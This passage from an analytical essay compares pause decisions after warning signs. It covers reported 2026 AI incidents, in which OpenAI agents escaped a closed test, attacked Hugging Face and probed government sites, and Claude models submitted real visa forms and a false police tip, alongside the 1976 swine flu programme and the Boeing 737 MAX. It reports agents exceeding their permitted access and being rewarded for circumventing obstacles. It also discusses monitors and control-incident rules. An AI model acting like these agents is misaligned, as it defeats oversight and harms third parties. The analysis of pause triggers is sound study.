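| 19 July | Another internal monitor raises an alert | On 20 July, OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |

So on 17 July OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim of an attack that its own agents had carried out.

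OpenAI had tools that might have caught the agents earlier. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not applied them to this test because it underestimated the system, according to Yang's Chinese news report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. A low initial estimate of a system's capabilities can make people less inclined to believe a warning and stop them from collecting the evidence that would have raised the estimate.

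### What a fixed trigger would have required on 27 June

The threshold formula can be used to estimate how small a risk would have justified stopping the test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. Suppose that stopping the test for a few days would have cost $200,000 and prevented the incident. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if the chance of such an incident was above 5% on the lower estimate (0.2/4), or 1.3% on the higher one (0.2/15). The true thresholds would be lower, because these calculations leave out the harm to Hugging Face and the training that OpenAI later suspended.

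By 27 June there were two warning signs, the behaviour that staff had seen in May and the new alert. Suppose that one test in a hundred leads to a serious escape, and that each sign is four times as likely before an escape as otherwise. One sign raises the probability to about 4%, which is between the two thresholds, and both together raise it to about 14%. The signs overlapped, since both involved the message board, but even if the second is counted as only twice as likely before an escape, the result is about 7%. A team that considers each sign separately can therefore reasonably dismiss both, even though together they would justify a stop.

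OpenAI has since adopted a fixed trigger, an observable condition set in advance that changes what the company does when it is met. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

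Staff had traced the 27 June alert to something the agents were really doing, so it wasn't a false positive. If moving through the network by an unapproved route counts as a likely violation of a critical boundary, the August rule would have required a pause that day. In June, staff could accept that an alert was genuine and still decide that it didn't matter. Under the August rule they no longer can, although someone must still decide what counts as "critical".

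But this is a weak test of the rule. The people who wrote it knew what the June alert had looked like, so it would be surprising if the rule missed it. Anyone looking back also sees a single alert followed by a serious incident, whereas the staff on call were probably handling others that came to nothing. The number of those other alerts can determine whether the rule saves money, and an investigation of one incident does not supply it. Suppose that three alerts in a year precede a serious incident. If there are 30 alerts in all, stopping a test each time costs $6 million and saves between $12 million and $45 million. If there are 300, it costs $60 million and saves the same amount.

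OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But when it made the June decision, OpenAI already had reason to doubt that its test environment was closed, because it knew that agents had reached the internet without permission.

### The pauses of August and September

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a pause in testing, not training. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run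 was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

The August measures are better described as a response to several pieces of evidence than to the incident alone. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that this internal policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and chief executive Sam Altman said that no single event had been decisive.

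Outsiders had little means of checking this explanation. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, mentions online commenters who wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for a disappointing training run. The suspicion resembles the one about Anthropic's computing capacity in April. But OpenAI accepted a lasting increase in its computing needs, which a company that only wanted an excuse would have no reason to do. It estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

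On 20 September, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access managed to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and paused training of its most advanced models for a second time, according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, and Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That same week, it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It also decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

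Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient, and they plainly failed to keep agents contained. Detection may have improved, because OpenAI found the September escape within five days, whereas it took twelve days to discover an attack that began on 8 July. But the September incident may have been larger than OpenAI reported. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

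Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to have its testers attack the system again. These conditions are easier to check than the White House's vague condition for releasing Mythos Preview, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. The company said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

### More capable models or badly built tests

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent test failures happened because the test environments were faulty, not because models outsmarted the people overseeing them. In Thallam's view, security standards that are years old would have prevented the failures.

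Anthropic's incidents fit this reading well. In July, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. By mid-August several companies had disclosed such incidents, but ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that only OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test. In the other cases, people had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

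The Hugging Face case fits less well. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one for internal use, and its report identifies the more advanced model as the main driver of the intrusion. That is some evidence that capability mattered, although a fair comparison would need the same number of runs for each model. According to Liu, AISI also found, in a routine test reported in August, that the latest models from both companies took unauthorised actions on the internet. So the problem wasn't confined to one company's environment, though people who build tests can share the same bad habits.

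Both readings can be true, because an escape requires a gap and a model that uses it:

P(escape) = P(gap) × P(the model finds and uses the gap | there is a gap).

Suppose that 40% of test environments have a gap. An older model that finds and uses the gap in 1% of those environments escapes in 0.4% of all tests. A newer model that does so in 25% of them escapes in 10% of all tests. If engineers reduce the share of environments with a gap to 2%, the newer model escapes in only 0.5% of tests. The newer model made escapes common, but better environments would have prevented nearly all of them.

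For the same reason, a fault in the environment rules out a capability jump only if weaker models would also have used it. A developer could check this by running last year's models in the same environment.

The second factor in the formula also includes what a model is inclined to do. When Anthropic edited a record of one of its incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. But Anthropic's models never left the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Its agents also had a very large amount of computing time for problems that may have been impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%.

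Each explanation calls for different measures. Faulty environments need better isolation, monitoring, and checks on the contractors who build tests. Bad inclinations need changes to the rewards in training. Delaying a larger model makes most sense if models are starting to find gaps faster than engineers can close them. The September escape is modest evidence that they are, because it came a month after OpenAI had tightened its systems. Thallam thinks that whether the models lived up to their marketing doesn't matter for making the world safer. That is true of isolation, which is worth having either way, but not of a long delay, which is far more burdensome and achieves little if the only problem was a badly configured network.

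### Anthropic's October disclosures and November delay

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken further unintended actions during tests and internal use. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

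IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) identifies the model behind the tip as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Submitting a web form takes little skill, so the episode was about as likely without a capability jump as with one. It is better evidence about supervision, because the model sent the tip in July and Anthropic did not notice until late September.

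*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This reversible step removes the opportunity for models to bypass site limits, whatever the cause, but testers learn less about how models behave on real websites.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next measure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In terms of the threshold formula, the prior alone was high enough to justify it.

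The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A likely reason is that Anthropic continues smaller-scale research while its competitors keep going at full speed. The benefit of the delay therefore depends almost entirely on how much Anthropic improves its security and alignment in those weeks, and the same is true of any pause that one company takes alone. Altman had said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

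### How governments responded

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. In September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

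The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hoefer explains that in a "control incident", the guidance's central term, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near-misses and recommends that companies find the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart a system.

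The alert of 27 June would probably have qualified as a control incident, but existing law would probably not have required a report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 set the normal deadline at 72 hours. But the definitions are narrow, and no escape so far has clearly met them.

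The deadlines matter as well as the definitions. If California's 15-day deadline had run from the June alert, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, at the height of the attack. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 30 June, leaving an official only eight days to read it and act before the attack began.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, because the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes an attack that caused no death, injury, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws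 on reporting by The New York Times, says the Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, which is when the OpenAI incident happened.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November, the British prime minister's office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, and the usefulness of its disclosure rules would depend on whether they covered tests inside companies.

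### How selective reporting biases the record

For now, companies mostly decide what to report and when. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its model Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

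Even good outside investigations depend on what a company chooses to share. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, about 1,300 records of what its agents had done and reasoned. They found that around 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. This excluded the June decision, so what the public knows about that decision comes from OpenAI.

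These omissions can distort the estimates behind later decisions. Suppose 5 out of 100 warnings precede a serious incident and 95 come to nothing. If the public learns of all 5 serious cases but only 19 of the harmless ones, the record shows 5 serious cases in 24 warnings, or 21%, when the true rate is 5%. Officials who relied on that record would overreact to the next warning. If companies instead hid most of the serious cases, the record would make warnings look too harmless. Nobody can correct for the bias without knowing which kinds of cases are missing.

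The choice of denominator can be just as misleading. In July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and disclosed three incidents, about one in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a later, much wider search that found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, about one in 120 million. The second rate is thousands of times lower, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's models became that much safer, because a transcript from a run in which the model had no chance to do harm provides almost no evidence of what it would do if it had one.

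A company that searches hard for incidents also tends to look worse than one that doesn't, because its public record shows more of them. If a company would find and report 80% of its serious incidents, the absence of a report has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for a serious incident having occurred, which is fairly reassuring. If it would report only 10%, the ratio is 0.9, and the absence of a report is almost no evidence either way.

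Legal risk also discourages candour. A useful incident report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and prosecutors and plaintiffs want the same information. Investigations like Alabama's may be justified, but they give other companies a reason to record less.

METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. A complete log would show how many alerts came to nothing, which is missing information needed to judge the 27 June decision. The federal guidance sets up channels for companies to report incidents and near-misses, but it is voluntary, so companies can choose which ones to report.

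## Swine flu, 1976: mass vaccination after one outbreak

In 1976 the United States government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a strain of influenza that had killed one person. No pandemic came, and the vaccine turned out to have a rare but serious side effect. The case is much better documented than the two AI incidents. At the government's request, Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the decision from files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Sencer and Millar, two of the officials responsible, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006).

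### From Fort Dix to a national programme

In January 1976, about 19,000 people were at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and roughly a third of them were recruits in training (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). Many recruits fell ill, mostly with the flu strain that was already circulating. On 4 February, Private David Lewis left his sickbed for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died. Samples from Lewis and a few others contained a different virus, related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed it had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. Health officials searched the surrounding communities and then the country, and found no further outbreak.

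David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), took the matter to the government's immunisation advisers on 10 March. People under 50 had no antibodies against the virus, and for the first time laboratories had found a possible pandemic strain early enough for manufacturers to make vaccine for everyone. President Ford announced the vaccination programme on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million.

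The manufacturers' insurers then refused to cover claims for injuries from the vaccine. Congress resolved this in August by directing such claims to the federal government, and vaccination began on 1 October. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Sencer and Millar put the total at 45 million.

### Two alarms about the vaccine

On 11 October three people over 70 with heart disease died soon after receiving injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. *Starting and Stopping*, Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter on these months, reports that Donald Millar, who ran the programme at CDC, replied that ten to twelve of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If clinics give a million people of that age a harmless vaccine, 100 to 120 of them will die within a day. Scattered deaths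 after vaccination were therefore almost no evidence against the vaccine. A cluster at one clinic was stronger evidence, since a bad batch could have caused it, but tests of the batch found no contamination and the states soon resumed vaccination.

The second alarm was real. In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. By 14 December CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, and 30 of the patients had been vaccinated in the month before their symptoms began. Only about a fifth of Americans had been vaccinated, so about 10 would be expected if the vaccine were harmless. Doctors who had heard of the suspected link were probably more likely to report vaccinated patients, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*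 reports that early surveillance found the syndrome about seven times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people.

The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives the excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome as about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or 400 to 450 in all. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death per two million people vaccinated, or about 20 in all.

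### The analysis by Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet

On 30 September, the day before vaccination began, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published a decision analysis of the programme in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The three worked on it over dinners at Schoenbaum's house, according to *From jurisdiction to veridiction* (Zhikharevich and Paul, 2025), a history of how economic analysis entered American vaccine policy. Kavet had an economic model of influenza control, and McNeil was interested in decision analysis.

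They still needed a probability, so they surveyed epidemiologists by the Delphi method, which collects experts' estimates anonymously and usually lets them revise their answers after seeing the group's. Some of the scientists who had advised the government took part. Neustadt and Fineberg report that these scientists took part as a favour to a colleague and resented having to put numbers on their judgments.

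The main calculation used a 10% probability of an epidemic. Without any prevention, an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion, including $3 billion for people at high risk, so the expected loss was about $600 million. Buying the vaccine cost $0.50 for each person in the target population, and administering it cost another $0.50. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would therefore cost $213 million, which looks worthwhile if it prevents much more than a third of the expected loss.

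But Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everyone did not give the largest net benefit. A programme can be worthwhile as a whole and still include groups for whom the extra cost exceeds the extra benefit. Their figures supported a programme for adults aged 25 and over if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. The researchers saw no economic reason to limit the programme to people at high risk.

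Sencer and Millar object that researchers now regard young children as an important source of spread. If so, vaccinating children also protects adults, and a calculation that leaves this out underestimates the benefit of childhood vaccination.

How sensitive was the result? The net benefit varied with the target group, the cost of administration and the acceptance rate. Zhikharevich and Paul describe extensive sensitivity analyses, whereas *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States* (1999) claims to improve on the 1976 paper by varying several key inputs. The 59% figure allows a rough check. Suppose that the benefit rises in proportion to both the probability of an epidemic, p, and the acceptance rate, a, while the cost stays fixed. The programme for adults over 25 then breaks even when

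p × a = 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.059.

If the probability of a pandemic is 20%, the programme needs an acceptance rate of only about 30% to pay for itself. If the probability is below 5.9%, the programme cannot pay for itself even if everyone accepts vaccination. *Sencer Decides*, Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter on the March meetings, reports that most of the government's advisers had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The programme could therefore have been anything from a clear loss to a good investment, depending on which estimate was right.

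In August, about 53% of Americans told pollsters they intended to get the vaccine, already below the 59% needed to justify the program. About three in ten adults eventually got it. At that rate, an epidemic would have had to be about 20% likely for the program to be justified.

The probability of a pandemic should also have fallen over the summer, because nobody found a second outbreak and reports of swine flu from Manila and Taiwan proved false. If a coming pandemic had a 40% chance of staying hidden until September, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate from 10% to about 4%, too low to justify the programme at any acceptance rate. Sencer and Millar point out that in 1918 several months passed between the first outbreak, in April, and the widespread ones. If the chance of a quiet summer before a pandemic was 80%, the estimate falls only to about 8%, but even then the programme was justified only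 if at least 72% of adults over 25 accepted the vaccine.

### Making the vaccine and giving it

In his memorandum of 13 March, Sencer called the situation "go or no go". The decision was urgent because manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's production. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, they could not start again for several months.

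That deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Nobody had to decide in March whether to use it, but Sencer combined manufacture, planning, vaccination and surveillance in one recommendation to be settled within two weeks. Neustadt and Fineberg list this "premature commitment" among the main faults of the decision.

At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, had asked at what point in the progress of the disease and of the preparations the government would stop and stockpile the vaccine, but nobody answered. In April he wrote to Sencer that vaccination did not need to go ahead unless there was another outbreak. By June, Albert Sabin, the polio vaccine pioneer who had supported Ford's announcement, was also arguing for a stockpile.

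The costs in the 1976 paper allow a rough estimate of what it was worth to separate making the vaccine from giving it. Making enough for everyone costs about $107 million, and giving it costs about the same. Suppose that vaccinating in advance prevents half of a $6 billion loss, and that vaccinating after a second outbreak prevents 40%, because some people fall ill before they are vaccinated. The table gives the expected gain over doing nothing, in millions of dollars.

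| Probability of a pandemic | Make and give at once | Make, then wait for a second outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −153 | −61 |
| 5% | −63 | 8 |
| 10% | 87 | 123 |
| 20% | 387 | 352 |

On these figures, waiting is the best choice if the probability of a pandemic is between about 5% and 15%. If no pandemic comes, which almost every adviser thought more likely, waiting saves the cost of 213 million injections. It also spares people the side effects, which the table does not include.

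But the result depends heavily on how quickly people can be vaccinated. If late vaccination prevents only 20% of the loss, waiting gains only $3 million at a probability of 10%, and vaccinating at once is much better. CDC argued against the stockpile because of this timing problem. According to *Field Trials*, the chapter on the spring and early summer, CDC reasoned that a pandemic strain could spread widely in under two months, while most vaccination programmes would take two to three months and each person would need a further two weeks to develop immunity.

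Neustadt and Fineberg found weak assumptions in CDC's staff study. For example, it assumed clinics would close on Sundays and did not consider training emergency workers in advance as reservists. One state health commissioner told them that his state could have reached everyone reachable in six weeks. But the programme vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November, the highest weekly figure Neustadt and Fineberg give, and at that rate covering every adult would have taken about five months. People would surely have come forward faster during a visible pandemic, but nobody knows how much faster. Another of Alexander's arguments for waiting was that a campaign too late for the first wave could still weaken later ones.

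In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine, prepared the clinics and named a trigger for starting vaccinations, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They think this would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned.

The insurance dispute happened to give the government more than six months to wait. Nobody except trial volunteers received the vaccine before October, and there was no second outbreak. Yet the advisers reaffirmed mass vaccination in June and July. In a memo to the White House on 19 July, Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, listed the options of ending the programme or limiting it to people at high risk, but rejected both.

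The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later recommended setting points in advance for formal re-evaluation. Sencer replied that three reviews had taken place. Neustadt and Fineberg answer that a useful review needs a full, public list of the assumptions behind the original decision. Sencer's memorandum stated some of them, such as that the program could be finished in three months, but they wanted many more listed, including that each person would need only one dose and that no liability law would be needed. Ford kept hearing that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. That description would have stayed accurate even if a quiet summer had reduced the probability from, say, 10% to 4%.

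### Was the decision reasonable in March?

The decision to vaccinate should be judged on the evidence officials had in March 1976, not on the fact that no pandemic followed. If the chance of a pandemic was 10%, about nine in ten such programmes would prove unnecessary even if officials judged every case correctly.

Sencer and Millar think it did. The virus could spread between people, most of the population had no protection, and influenza vaccines had a long record of safe use. Officials feared that if they waited for proof of wider spread, the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government, wrote in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that his insistence on immediate vaccination rested on the science available.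 Walter Dowdle, then head of CDC's laboratories, recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that in March no evidence suggested either that a pandemic would occur or that it would not.

This is a good defence of making the vaccine. The egg supply was about to disappear. In the table above, ordering the vaccine and waiting is worth the cost once the probability reaches about 5%, which is well within the advisers' range. Valuing deaths and suffering at more than their economic cost would lower that threshold.

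It is a weaker defence of the commitment to inject everyone. According to Sencer, the best summary of the advisers' reasoning included the claim that every new strain found so far had led to a pandemic. But only three pandemics had been well observed, those of 1918, 1957 and 1968. New strains that died out would mostly have gone unnoticed, so the record would look much the same even if most new strains never caused a pandemic.

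Fear of blame was another reason to vaccinate people rather than store the vaccine. A senior official from another federal health agency warned Sencer that it would look bad if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. That was a real risk to CDC, but vaccinating people only to avoid blame would not have benefited the public.

It would be unfair to blame the officials for not foreseeing the Guillain-Barré cases. The first trials had 3,000 volunteers, and at a rate of one extra case per 100,000 people, a trial of that size has only a 3% chance of producing even one. But Alexander's objection did not depend on knowing the particular side effect. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into the body, especially into 200 million bodies. Sencer and Millar themselves conclude that such reactions show up only after many people have received a vaccine,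 which is a reason to start with those who have the most to gain.

The side effect also mattered more in December than it would have in March, because a pandemic now seemed less likely. Suppose that a pandemic would kill 10,000 out of 40 million unvaccinated people and that the vaccine would save them all. If the probability of a pandemic is 10%, vaccination saves 1,000 lives on average and causes about 20 deaths, but if the probability is 0.1%, it saves only 10 and still causes about 20 deaths. Someone could therefore consistently support both the original decision to vaccinate and the halt.

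Other countries did less with the same evidence. Britain prepared vaccine for high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile, while Canada's advisers recommended vaccination for about half the population. The World Health Organization advised its members to wait and see. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner, 2010) attributes this advice to limits on how much vaccine the member states could produce, so the advice isn't strong evidence of better judgment.

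### Bad administration and missing probabilities

Poor administration caused much of what went wrong, and a better estimate of the pandemic's probability would not have prevented those failures. In January 1976, before anyone had identified the virus, CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines. The proposal came back with the handwritten note "This is not a problem." Outside scientists urged the government to test two doses on children, but the first trials tested only one, which worked poorly. By November there was only enough suitable vaccine for about one child in twelve. One manufacturer made two million doses against the wrong strain. CDC staff had discussed the fact that some people were bound to die by coincidence soon after vaccination, but nobody prepared the states for these deaths.

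In *The Swine Flu Program*, Ahart (1977) told Congress on behalf of the General Accounting Office that CDC had reported spending about $103 million, and that the total cost might far exceed the $135 million appropriated. The programme also reduced CDC's credibility. Neustadt and Fineberg expected CDC to be accused of crying wolf the next time it issued a warning.

The advisers also failed to state probabilities. They had estimates in their heads in March but did not argue about them, and Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give their superiors a number. If the advisers had stated a range of 2% to 20%, Ford would have known that most of his experts thought a pandemic unlikely. An adviser who thought 2% and another who thought 20% would also have had to explain their reasons to each other. Averaging their estimates would not have been enough, since the advisers all relied on the same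 few pandemics and could easily have shared the same error.

Neustadt and Fineberg doubted that doctors would soon agree to give such numbers. As the nearest substitute, they proposed a version of Alexander's question: what evidence, about what and by when, would change the plan, and what would the new plan be? The advisers could have answered this without giving probabilities, and Ford could then have checked in July whether that evidence had appeared.

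## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: flights continued after the first crash

Unlike officials in the swine flu case, who acted without stating a probability, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a detailed numerical estimate of the danger after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, but still did too little. It expected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, yet let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on one. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

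### From the first crash to the groundings

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Airlines had been flying the model for only 17 months. A faulty sensor had misreported the angle at which the wing met the air, so software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down. It activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had removed mention of it from the flight manual with the FAA's approval. The fullest account of these events is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

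On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive. It told pilots to respond to such a fault with the existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", in which part of the tail moves without a command and pitches the aircraft up or down. The FAA had deleted a reference to the MCAS software from the draft. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information. On 27 November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a fix might take about six weeks.

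The FAA completed its risk assessment on 3 December, and an internal board reviewed it on 11 December. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the draft form for that meeting with the record of a 2019 hearing. The form lists 2,920.9 expected deaths but describes the risk as "sufficiently low" for flights to continue until airlines had installed the fix. The committee's report expresses the same result as more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, for a fleet that the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The estimate assumed the emergency directive was in force. The FAA expected the fix by July 2019.

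On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the 737 MAX by 12 March, and the FAA followed on the afternoon of 13 March. At the time, 387 of the aircraft were in service, 74 of them with US airlines. The grounding lasted 20 months.

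### How the FAA calculated the risk

The FAA used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The steps below follow a draft revision of the *TARAM Handbook* that the FAA released in March 2025 (MARPA, *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, 2025). Some details may differ from the 2011 handbook that applied at the time.

1. **Exposure.** Multiply the number of aircraft by the time they will fly. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years makes 144,000 aircraft-years. At eight hours a day, an illustrative figure, that is about 420 million flight hours.
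2. **Faults.** Multiply the flight hours by the rate at which the fault occurs. The flaw in MCAS was present on every MAX, so the relevant rate is that of the sensor failures that set it off. Analysts can estimate a rate by dividing past failures by hours flown. If there have been none, the draft suggests dividing 0.693 by the hours flown, which gives the rate at which a clean record would have had a 50% chance.
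3. **Crashes.** Multiply the number of faults by the probability that a fault leads to a crash. The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to recover.
4. **Deaths.** Multiply the number of crashes by the deaths in each. The FAA assumed that everyone on board would die, along with five people on the ground for every 100 on board.

If crew failure is the only thing that turns a fault into a crash, the first three steps reduce to

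expected crashes = flight hours × faults per hour × P(crew fails to recover).

If 1% of faults end in a crash, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 faults over the life of the fleet, or one every 280,000 flight hours.

### The risk in the months before a fix

The committee's staff convert the estimate into one crash every two years. That is the average over 30 years, but the fleet was due to grow from a few hundred aircraft to thousands, so most of the predicted crashes were far in the future. In the seven months from the December meeting to July, an average of about 400 aircraft would fly about 233 aircraft-years. Their share of the 15 crashes is

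15 × 233 / 144,000 = 0.024,

or a 2.4% chance of a crash before the fix. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of crew failure and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes over 30 years | Chance of a crash in seven months | Expected deaths in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 2.4% | 5 |
| 5% | 75 | 11% | 24 |
| 10% | 150 | 22% | 47 |
| 25% | 375 | 46% | 118 |
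| 50% | 750 | 70% | 237 |

Suppose that grounding costs $300,000 per aircraft per month, and that a regulator would spend $10 million to prevent one death. Grounding 400 aircraft for seven months then costs $840 million, which is worthwhile if it prevents at least 84 deaths. It would prevent that many if crews failed about 18% of the time. Keeping the aircraft in service is easy to defend if the failure rate is 1%, as the FAA assumed, but indefensible if it is 50%.

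### What one crash could show about the rate

Analysts following the draft handbook would check a model by using it to "predict" past accidents. When Lion Air 610 crashed, the fleet had about 240 aircraft and, assuming steady growth since the first deliveries, had flown about 170 aircraft-years. Under the FAA's assumptions, that much flying should have produced about two faults and 0.018 crashes, but there had already been one crash.

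The probability of at least one crash by then was about 1.8% if 1% of crews fail, and about 59% if half of them do. A crash was therefore about 33 times as likely under the higher crew failure rate. Someone who had given that rate a 5% probability before the crash should have raised it to about 64% afterwards. An underestimate of how often the sensor fails could also explain the mismatch with the FAA's model, but the true crash rate would still be much higher than the model implied.

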